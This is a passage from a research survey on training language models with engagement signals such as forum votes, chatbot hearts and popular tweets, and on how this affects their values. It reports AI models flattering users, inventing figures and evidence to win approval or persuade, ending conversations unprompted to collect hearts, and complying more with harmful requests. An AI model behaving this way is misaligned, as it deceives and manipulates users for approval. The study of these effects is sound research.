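Developers can also use votes to teach a model which of two answers to prefer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2022, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and a label marks the one Reddit users preferred.

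*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the dataset includes a pair of comments only when the later one has the higher score, because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes. Suppose someone asks how to rescue a salty soup. A reply posted at nine o'clock ends up with 40 points, and one posted at noon gets 60. The noon reply counts as preferred because it scored higher despite its late start. If it had got 30 points, the pair would be left out, since the earlier reply might have scored higher only because it was posted first.

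This rule sensibly corrects for posting time but only partly for visibility. Two comments posted a minute apart can get very different audiences if early votes lift one to the top of the page.

Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains and tests models on it. *VPO* (2024) also considers the difference in points, so a comment that beats another by 300 points to 10 is stronger evidence of a preference than one that wins 11 to 10. This accounts for the uncertainty of a narrow win, but it also gives the most confident labels to comments that went viral.

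A much larger project comes from the team behind Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected answers from Reddit, the question site Quora and Stack Exchange, a network of mostly technical question-and-answer boards. For each question they picked two answers at random and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained a reward model to give each answer a score r, using a standard formula for paired comparisons:

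probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the votes as well as possible.

Wang and colleagues first trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each site and tested how well it could judge chatbot answers. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

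| Source of the votes | Agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers | Success in picking the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |

Reddit votes barely helped predict which chatbot answer people would choose. Votes on mathematics answers predicted these choices as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, which suggests that what carries over to chatbots is a preference for correct and complete answers. That preference has little to do with whether the voters care more about tradition or excitement.

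Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange for the full experiment and trained models on about 15 million pairs. More data and larger models made the reward model better at detecting flawed answers, but didn't steadily improve its predictions of subjective preferences. They also used the reward model in Alibaba's internal training process, where it improved results on the company's own tests by 4 to 8 per cent. So a major developer has documented its use of forum votes, though it chose the forum where votes reflect entertainment least.

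Other collections record reactions to entertainment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses upvotes on r/Jokes and on r/WritingPrompts, where people post short stories, as well as awards that readers gave to a small fraction of about 2.5 million story comments. A model that writes jokes should probably learn from data like these. But if a developer mixed them into general preference data, training would reward amusement in contexts where people want something else.

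### Training on users' reactions

Chatbots now collect user reactions too. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained models on the hearts that people gave to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They argued that paid raters, who follow written guidelines, may not share ordinary users' priorities.

The researchers wanted a reaction that was clearly positive, common enough to learn from and related to whether people come back. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise for thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but these are still correlations. Cheerful people who like chatbots may give more hearts and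 also return more often.

About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive one. The method treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who are happy with an answer never press anything. The model therefore learns which answers people like, but also when they use hearts, which is often to end a conversation warmly.

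Next, the team trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by models trained on raters' choices or annotations. The team compared the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
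|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is statistically solid but small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 19 per cent. Replies became more cheerful without becoming longer, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

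Part of the increase came from unprompted goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a confused user. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful, which should stop the model from ending conversations for no reason.

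The heart predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. Removing such cases from its training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counter the effect, but safety still got somewhat worse.

This applies engagement ranking to a chatbot, and Han and colleagues cite recommendation systems as their inspiration. As in a feed, the result depends on which reactions get the most weight. Weighting heart reactions heavily made the chatbot sweet and eager to say goodbye. Nobody scored its answers for Schwartz values, but warmth and encouragement are closer to caring, or to giving pleasure, than to thrills or success.

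OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage angry or impulsive behaviour. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

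Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The company relied on the trial results and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

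The use of thumbs-up ratings is documented, but OpenAI inferred that they contributed to the flattery. It called this an "early assessment", and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a model trained the same way but without the new reward, which would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Moral tests built from votes

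After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases. One widely used sycophancy test relies on votes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", and other users vote on the comments.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used these verdicts in a benchmark called ELEPHANT. They took 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 where it didn't, then prompted eight models for an opinion on them. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of the cases where the top comment assigned blame, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. A response counted as agreeing with the voters if it acknowledged any wrongdoing by the writer, so a stricter rule would have given a higher figure.

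In one case, the writer couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment blamed the writer, because visitors should take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. This may be flattery, or it may reflect a moral view that gives more weight to intentions than to rules.

Votes affect such a benchmark by influencing which dilemmas people notice. A story about a wedding ruined by a jealous sister will attract more readers than one about how to divide the care of a parent fairly, so a collection that requires many votes or a clear verdict will contain more stories like the wedding one. The writers are also self-selected and tell only their own side.

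Second, the benchmark takes its verdict from the comment with the most votes, which may not reflect the majority view. If one comment blaming the writer gets 500 votes and six comments clearing the writer get 100 each, the benchmark records that the writer was in the wrong, even though the other side got 600 votes in total. A comment can get the most votes because it is witty or early. The label also doesn't record how divided people were, so a model loses as much for disagreeing with a near-even verdict as for excusing something almost everyone condemned.

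A model may therefore disagree with the verdict because it is flattering the user, because it is more lenient than the forum with everyone, or because the top comment is a poor summary of what readers thought. Checking the other 2,000 posts helps catch a model that blames everybody but can't separate flattery from leniency, because either would make a model clear too many people.

A later version of ELEPHANT adds a better check by taking conflicts in which the voters cleared the writer and retelling each from the other person's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs, along with 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, to compare chatbots' ordinary interfaces with the direct connections that software developers use. The results differed, so a score from one may not describe what users of the other experience.

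If Anna wrote the original post and Ben is the other person, there are four possible results:

| When Anna tells the story | When Ben tells the story | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is cleared | Ben is blamed | The model is consistent and agrees with the voters |
| Anna is blamed | Ben is cleared | The model is consistent but disagrees with the voters |
| Anna is cleared | Ben is cleared | The model sides with whoever is asking, or thinks that neither did much wrong |
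| Anna is blamed | Ben is blamed | The model is harsh, or thinks that both were at fault |

The third result is much better evidence of sycophancy than disagreement with a single verdict, because it doesn't depend on the voters being right. It is especially strong if the model tells Anna that Ben was at fault and tells Ben that Anna was. The second result shows a difference in moral judgement, which matters to someone comparing a model's values with people's. Researchers could further separate flattery from leniency by having a neutral narrator tell the same story and checking whether the verdict changes when Anna or Ben is the user.

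ELEPHANT also compares models with people on 3,027 open requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their answers, compared with 22 per cent of the human answers, and accepted the question's assumptions in 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent. Strangers who give advice online can be blunt, so part of the gap may reflect their manners rather than a fault in the models. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't treat the human answers as correct.

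Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy as excessively protecting a person's "face", or desired self-image. The Schwartz value called face is closely related and of middling importance, so a flattering chatbot gives it more weight than most people do. They also found that existing preference datasets reward sycophantic answers, which would help explain why models flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests that explanation by running ELEPHANT on versions of three open model families saved at each stage of training. If a model flatters people before it has seen any preference data, those data can't be the only cause. However, the earliest versions are hard to assess because many of their answers are incoherent.

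Other researchers have measured the harm directly, without relying on a forum's verdict. In the experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the non-sycophantic version to believe that the user had been in the wrong, whatever the facts, and to stay polite. The title gives the main result. Because the experiment compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, it can't show how either would compare with a chatbot that judged each conflict on the facts.

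A voted benchmark can also become a source of values. If a developer releases only the versions of a model that agree with r/AmITheAsshole, or trains a model until it does, the forum's readers help set the model's moral standards. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the sycophancy tests it adopted, so it isn't known whether this has happened there. Retold pairs carry less of this risk because a model can pass them by being consistent, even when it disagrees with the crowd.

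## Experiments that train models on engaging content

Developers train models on posts and votes. To measure the effect on a model, researchers train copies of it on different material and compare them. In some experiments, the model learns to predict popular posts and can pick up whatever those posts have in common. In others, the model writes its own posts and training favours the ones an audience likes, so it can also develop habits that no human post contained. Both approaches have damaged models in measurable ways, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether either changes a model's Schwartz values.

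### Training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small language models on English-language tweets. "Brain rot" is slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds.

The experiment compared two sets of tweets. Tweets in the popular set had at most 30 tokens and a popularity score above 500, based on reactions such as likes and reposts. Tweets in the control set had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and the models trained on it for three passes. Other copies of the models trained on mixtures of the two sets. Every copy then received the same brief training in following instructions.

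The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model whose performance fell most. In the reasoning test, the model has to answer school science questions step by step. In the common-words test, it has to pick out the most frequent words in a long text.

| Share of popular tweets | Reasoning | Common words | Average of 13 long-context tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 |
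| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 71.0 |

The model generally did worse as the proportion of popular tweets in the mixture increased. In their summary, Xing and colleagues highlight a fall from 83.7 to 52.3 on one of the 13 long-context tests. The average across all 13 fell less, from 89.7 to 71.0.

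Much of the drop in reasoning scores seems to come from the model trained on popular tweets no longer writing out its reasoning. It gave no reasoning in about three-quarters of its wrong answers. When the researchers didn't ask for step-by-step answers, it scored only 4.6 points below the control model, compared with 14.9 points when they did. The model may simply have learned to be brief from training on more than a million tokens of very short posts.

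The other three models, all from the Qwen family, scored 4 to 7 points lower in reasoning after training on popular tweets than after training on the control tweets. The long-context loss ranged from less than 1 point in Qwen 3 4B to 20 points in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 5 points on the science questions after training on popular tweets, but that run had no control set.

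### Popularity and length

The main experiment can't show that popularity caused the damage, because the popular tweets were also short and the control tweets were long. Both sets were also unusual within the researchers' collection, where only 2.8 per cent of tweets were popular enough for the popular set and only 1.3 per cent were long enough for the control set.

Xing and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with Llama 3 8B, selecting tweets by length alone or by popularity alone. The next table compares the model trained on short tweets with the one trained on long tweets, and the model trained on popular tweets with the one trained on ignored tweets. The risk score measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

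| Tweets selected by | Reasoning | Long-context average | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity alone | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity alone did more harm to reasoning than length alone, while length had a much larger effect on safety. Brevity can't explain the popularity result, because popular tweets were about 10 per cent longer on average than ignored ones. Popular tweets made up 2.84 per cent of the collection's tweets and 2.86 per cent of its tokens, while ignored tweets made up 42.7 per cent of the tweets but only 39.0 per cent of the tokens.

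This is the best evidence so far that selecting for engagement changes what a model learns, but it doesn't show which features of the popular tweets matter. A film star's joke and a bus company's reply to a passenger, for example, differ in many ways besides their number of likes. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a poor post can become popular because its author is famous, and they didn't divide reactions by views. In the main experiment, 14 per cent of the ignored tweets were exact duplicates, compared with 5 per cent of the popular ones, so at least some of the ignored tweets weren't careful writing that people had overlooked.

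Two more comparison runs suggest that the popularity of the tweets explains only part of the damage. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary web pages instead of tweets, its reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 66.6. That drop is more than half of the 20-point loss from popular tweets, so much of the loss may come from retraining a finished model on any small dataset. Random tweets lowered reasoning by almost the same amount, to 66.8, but they also cut the long-context average to 76.4, while web pages left it at 90.3. A developer who scraped tweets without regard to popularity would get about three-quarters of the long-context damage that popular tweets cause.

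### Recovery through clean data

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model trained only on popular tweets. They trained some copies on up to 50,000 instruction-following examples, and others on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web pages or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets. The instruction examples helped most, but no treatment fully restored the model.

| Measure | Gap to the original model before repair | Smallest gap after repair |
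|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long-context average | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk score | 27.4 | 17.4 |

The model regained more than half of its lost long-context ability but hardly any of its lost reasoning ability. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalized. But training on web pages may be a poor way to restore reasoning, since it also lowered an undamaged model's reasoning score by more than 10 points. Applying the same repairs to the copy trained on control tweets would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the popular tweets.

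The damage also depended on how much each batch of tweets changed the model. When the researchers made the adjustments a tenth as large, the gap in long-context scores between training on popular tweets and training on control tweets shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Because the tweets were the last thing the model trained on, the experiment doesn't show what happens when tweets are a small part of trillions of tokens.

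### What the personality scores mean

The results most relevant to human values come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. The traits it measures include psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse) and agreeableness (warmth and cooperation). Each question describes a situation and offers several responses. A model's score for a trait is the percentage of its valid answers that fit that trait, according to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).

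Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 before training on any tweets, 39.7 after training on the control tweets, which were long and had drawn no reactions, and 75.7 after training on the popular ones. The control tweets therefore account for about half of the rise. The score didn't climb steadily with the share of popular tweets. It was 39.3 at 20 per cent, 29.4 at 50 per cent and 74.1 at 80 per cent. Xing and colleagues report one score for each mixture, without a margin of error, so the dip may be noise, but noise that large would also make the jump harder to interpret.

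The other models barely resemble Llama:

| Model | Psychopathy, no tweets | Psychopathy, control tweets | Psychopathy, popular tweets | Agreeableness, control tweets | Agreeableness, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

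Training on tweets didn't consistently raise models' psychopathy scores. Both popular and control tweets raised Llama's score but lowered Qwen 3 4B's to almost zero. In all four models, popular tweets led to more psychopathy and less agreeableness than control tweets did, though the differences were small outside Llama.

The wording of the tweets may be the reason. The popular set was angrier and more insulting than the control set, and its average score for negative sentiment was three times as high. But the tweets these models trained on differed in length as well as popularity. The researchers published no personality scores for the run that varied only popularity, or for the runs with random tweets and web pages, so the effect of popularity on personality is unknown.

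In a separate comparison, the researchers had a GPT model sort tweets by quality instead of engagement. Under its instructions, junk included clickbait, conspiracy theories and posts that flaunt "personal success, exotic vacations, perfect relationships". Such posts express something close to the values of achievement and hedonism. Llama scored slightly lower on narcissism after training on the junk than after training on the high-quality tweets (20.9 against 24.2) and higher on agreeableness (82.0 against 70.6). Its psychopathy score was also higher after the junk (46.1 against 25.8), but it was only 9.3 after a mixture with 80 per cent junk. The comparison is a weak test of whether boastful tweets make a model more self-absorbed, because boasts were only one of several kinds of junk, but it gives no evidence that they do.

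A single model's scores can also change without further training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model that scored low on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism until the researchers put an invented word it had learned earlier into its instructions. All three scores then rose to near the top of the scale. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), models' answers to personality questionnaires drifted after the models read stories about bullying and betrayal. The researchers caution against treating this as evidence of a genuine personality.

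Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT by arguing that it tests decisions in concrete situations instead of asking a model to describe itself, and that rewording the questions changes the results little. But a damaged model that answered partly at random would score well above 2 on psychopathy without having become callous. If about half the options fit the trait, guessing could explain a score of 39.7, but not one of 75.7. Weakened safety training might also make a model stop avoiding the callous options, and the rise in Llama's risk score is consistent with this.

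TRAIT measures how someone tends to behave rather than what they care about, which is what the Schwartz values describe. A timid person, for example, may care a great deal about adventure. No trait in the test corresponds to the Schwartz values of stimulation, hedonism or achievement, so a model could become less agreeable without changing how it ranks those three.

A model's reasoning can get weaker without its picture of people getting worse. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that training on social media posts made most of the models it tested better at matching human opinions on the SimBench benchmark. One model that already did well stayed about the same or got slightly worse. The training posts weren't chosen for going viral, so the result shows only that a model can learn something accurate about people from their posts.

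### Rewarding a model for approval

A model that learns from popular tweets imitates what other people wrote. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained models on whichever of their own messages an audience preferred. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The social media task worked like this:

1. The model receives a news article and writes two posts about it. Its instructions are to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.
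2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 audience members, each of whom picks the post they would like.
3. The post that most of them prefer becomes a training example, and the other is discarded.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the posts. The audience members are characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

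The next table shows the text-feedback results on new material. GPT-4o judged whether each message was false or harmful.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts preferred over the untrained model's | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Posts with figures that aren't in the article | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe or illegal acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
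| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |

El and Zou describe the change in Qwen's posts as 188.6 per cent more disinformation, meaning that about three more posts in every hundred contained an invented figure. Llama's posts also became more popular but contained fewer invented figures than before. The rise in unsafe encouragement was three or four posts out of about a thousand.

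A post counted as disinformation only if GPT-4o found numbers or quantities in it that weren't in the article. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This check would miss an invented quotation, and it could flag a correct total of figures in the article.

The social media results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Both models again learned to win more likes. But across both audiences and both training methods, invented figures became more common in only three of eight comparisons and less common in the other five. Populist language and misleading sales pitches each increased in all eight, although some of the increases in misleading pitches could have been due to chance. The evidence that seeking approval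 leads to worse messages is therefore stronger for politics and sales than for social media.

In one test, 38 human participants compared sales pitches and chose the trained Llama model's 56 per cent of the time, close to the rate predicted with simulated customers. El and Zou didn't test the social media posts on people, who might know the news story and dislike a post that gets it wrong.

The experiment also lacks a copy trained on randomly chosen posts, which would show what the training does regardless of the audience's preferences. There is reason to think this matters. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of a rare feature among the training examples. Even if a post with an invented figure always won, the share would rise from 1.7 per cent to about 3.3 per cent:

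highest possible share among winners = 1 − (1 − 0.0166)² = 0.033

Yet the share of Qwen's posts containing invented figures rose to 4.0 per cent with simple selection and 4.8 per cent with text feedback. The audience may have favoured posts with any figures, true or false, so the model used more figures and got more of them wrong. Alternatively, the extra training itself may have made the model less reliable. Training on even control tweets and ordinary web pages made Llama 3 8B less reliable in other ways.

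Filtering viral posts out of the training data could stop a model from imitating them, but it would do little for a model rewarded for approval, because that model learns from responses it generates itself. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye when it was rewarded for heart reactions.

### Replications and related experiments

No independent team seems to have rerun either experiment. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the Brain Rot tweets, but only to test methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

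*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication of *Moloch's Bargain*. Its models played the prosecutor in real trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims much easier to identify than in a social media post.

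When the juror was hard to convince, training the smaller of the two main models raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so persuasion didn't require lying. An honest argument and an invented witness earned the same reward if they moved the juror equally far.

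Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Models trained to recognize invented claims became almost perfect at spotting them but still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Penalizing each such tactic cut their number by more than half, but the models also gained much less in persuasiveness. This suggests that developers who reward engagement have to penalize bad methods in the reward itself.

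Training on real users' approval can change a model too, though the recorded changes are milder. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models trained on people's preferences scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user, on a ten-point scale. The models also wrote longer answers, which users tended to prefer.

Models also mislead without any such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents running competing businesses sent one another 2,583 emails. Of these, 12.6 per cent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, although the simulation was not designed to provoke this. An experiment on engagement therefore has to measure how often a model misleads both before and after training.

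### The missing experiment on values

No published experiment appears to vary only whether training data was selected for engagement and then measure a model's Schwartz values. In a related experiment, *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples chosen to express a particular value. This also strengthened related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values they tried made models more validating and sycophantic. *VASTU* (2026) uses the Schwartz values to guide prompted models in predicting which Reddit comments will be popular, based on upvotes, but doesn't test how training on those comments changes a model.

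A suitable experiment would need view counts as well as likes. For each popular post, researchers would find a less popular one by the same author, on the same topic, of similar length and with a similar number of views. A gardener's two posts about tomatoes might each have 5,000 views, but one has 400 likes and the other 12. The researchers would then train copies of a model on different sets of posts:

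| Training set | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Less popular posts from the pairs | The baseline for the popular posts |
| Popular posts from the pairs | The effect of engagement, with author, topic and length held constant |
| The same popular posts, weighted so that every value is as common as in the baseline | Whether any shift comes from the values in the posts or from something else, such as their style |
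| The most popular posts on the platform | The full effect of selection, including its effect on topics and authors |
| Random posts | The effect of training on posts in general |
| Ordinary web pages | The effect of further training of any kind |

The unmatched popular posts matter because selecting posts by engagement favors certain topics as well as certain wording. If posts about ski jumps get more likes than posts about visiting a sick parent, matching by topic would remove that difference from the comparison.

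Before training, researchers should measure the values expressed in each set of posts, with people rating a random sample. Epstein and colleagues describe earlier models that detect whether a Reddit post supports or opposes a value. This distinction would keep boasts from being counted as humility. If the popular posts were no more hedonistic than the others, there would be little reason to expect training on them to produce a more hedonistic model.

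Every copy should then go through the same post-training, with measurements before and after. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers has the most influence on the values a model expresses, so a shift caused by popular posts might disappear before the model reaches users. Each run would also need repeating, since Llama's erratic psychopathy scores show that a single run can establish little. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated all five of its training procedures with two additional random seeds, which is a reasonable standard.

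Two existing methods could measure the outcome. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer on 242 questionnaire items into scores for the ten original Schwartz values. This picks up small shifts that wouldn't change the model's most likely answer. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives models dilemmas from Reddit and has them choose among four actions, each linked to a Schwartz value. If hedonism rose on the questionnaire but not in the choices, the model would probably have learned to talk about pleasure differently without giving it more weight in its advice. Researchers should subtract each model's average from its scores, as with human respondents.

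The result could be expressed as the proportion of the slant in the posts that reaches the model:

pass-through = difference between the models' scores on a value ÷ difference between the training sets' scores on it

Suppose popular posts express hedonism 0.5 standard deviations more strongly than less popular ones, and the model trained on the popular posts scores 0.05 standard deviations higher on hedonism. The pass-through is then 0.1, so most of the slant hasn't reached the model. A pass-through near 1 would mean the model reproduces almost all of the slant.

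Researchers could compare imitation with reward by adding another round in which each copy of the model writes its own posts. Half the copies would train on the posts that real people liked best, and the other half on posts picked at random. If only the copies trained on liked posts moved towards stimulation or achievement, reward would be the cause of the shift.

A smaller first step would be to rerun the simulations that El and Zou released and score the models' posts for all nineteen values before and after training. Their full set of experiments took only about 75 hours on a single chip. The main obstacle to the larger experiment is probably getting view counts from platforms, since outside researchers often don't have them.

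## Which values finished models express

Most tests find that finished AI models lean towards benevolence (which combines caring and dependability), universalism and security. If viral posts had strongly influenced the models, they should instead give more weight to stimulation, hedonism or achievement than people do. In one very large test, stimulation ranked first for many models, but the test's scoring also produced implausible results for people. A model's "values" in these studies are patterns in its answers, which depend heavily on what researchers ask it to do.

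### Answers to questionnaires

*Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models on realistic questions and scored them on the ten original Schwartz values. Benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest for most models. This is close to the human order, in which benevolence comes first and self-direction and universalism tie for second. Stimulation, hedonism and achievement were not among the leading values for most models.

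*Do LLMs Have Values?* reports nearly the opposite. Its 242 questions came from the World Values Survey, an international poll that about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. The researchers put them to 106 models and published the top three values for 22, including these:

| Who answered | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stimulation | Hedonism | Universalism |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation | Universalism | Achievement |
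| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stimulation | Achievement | Conformity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement | Stimulation | Conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Universalism | Hedonism | Benevolence |
| DeepSeek Chat | Stimulation | Self-direction | Achievement |
| People | Universalism | Power | Conformity |

Stimulation ranked first for 11 of the 22 models, achievement for five and hedonism for one, while benevolence ranked first for none. A model that had learned its values from viral media might show the same pattern.

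The last row is a reason to doubt the result. Power ranks at or near the bottom in most countries on questionnaires designed to measure the Schwartz values, so a method that ranks it second for people is probably measuring something else. The World Values Survey wasn't written to measure these values. The researchers counted each question for or against one or more of them, and stimulation may depend on very few questions. When they tried to change two small models' values, the stimulation scores moved only in multiples of an eighth, while most other scores moved in much finer steps. A few questions that chatbots nearly always answer in the same cheerful way could therefore put stimulation at the top.

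The study's more general finding, that models differ from people, is better supported because both answered the same questions. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest country's population than any two countries' answers differed from each other. About 92 per cent of the gap came from differences in the average answers rather than in how much the answers varied.

### Choices between two options

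A questionnaire asks about values in general, whereas advice usually means giving up one thing for another. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They grouped these values into four broad ones, then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose an option in each dilemma. A value's overall score was its average success against the other three:

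winning rate = (share won against value A + share won against value B + share won against value C) ÷ 3

If growth won 60 per cent of its contests against connection, 55 per cent against security and 50 per cent against achievement, its winning rate would be 55 per cent.

"Benevolence & Connection" had the lowest winning rate for all three models. "Exploration & Growth" significantly outperformed both connection and security, and was about level with "Achievement & Impact". About 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

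These choices favour personal goals, but they don't clearly favour thrills. "Exploration & Growth" covers autonomy and personal development as well as novelty, so it mixes stimulation with self-direction, a value people rank near the top. The dilemmas also come from people with a problem, so choosing "connection" may often mean staying with someone who treats the writer badly. Comparing the models' choices with those of a representative group of people would show whether the models undervalue connection or are giving ordinary advice.

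*RoleConflictBench* (2025) examined the values in models' reasoning about conflicts between social roles, such as parent and employee. The larger and more heavily trained models relied on benevolence, security and universalism. Power, stimulation and hedonism were absent from every model's reasoning. Pleasure is rarely relevant to dilemmas about duties, so its absence is only modest evidence that the models don't value it.

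### What models write for people

Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, studied what happens when a model rewrites someone else's words. Their experiments involved 465 participants from India and the United States. Some wrote comments on hostile threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to make them more constructive. The researchers then labelled the values in 336 pairs of originals and rewrites. Five values changed significantly:

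| Value | Share of value labels in people's comments | Share in GPT-4's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

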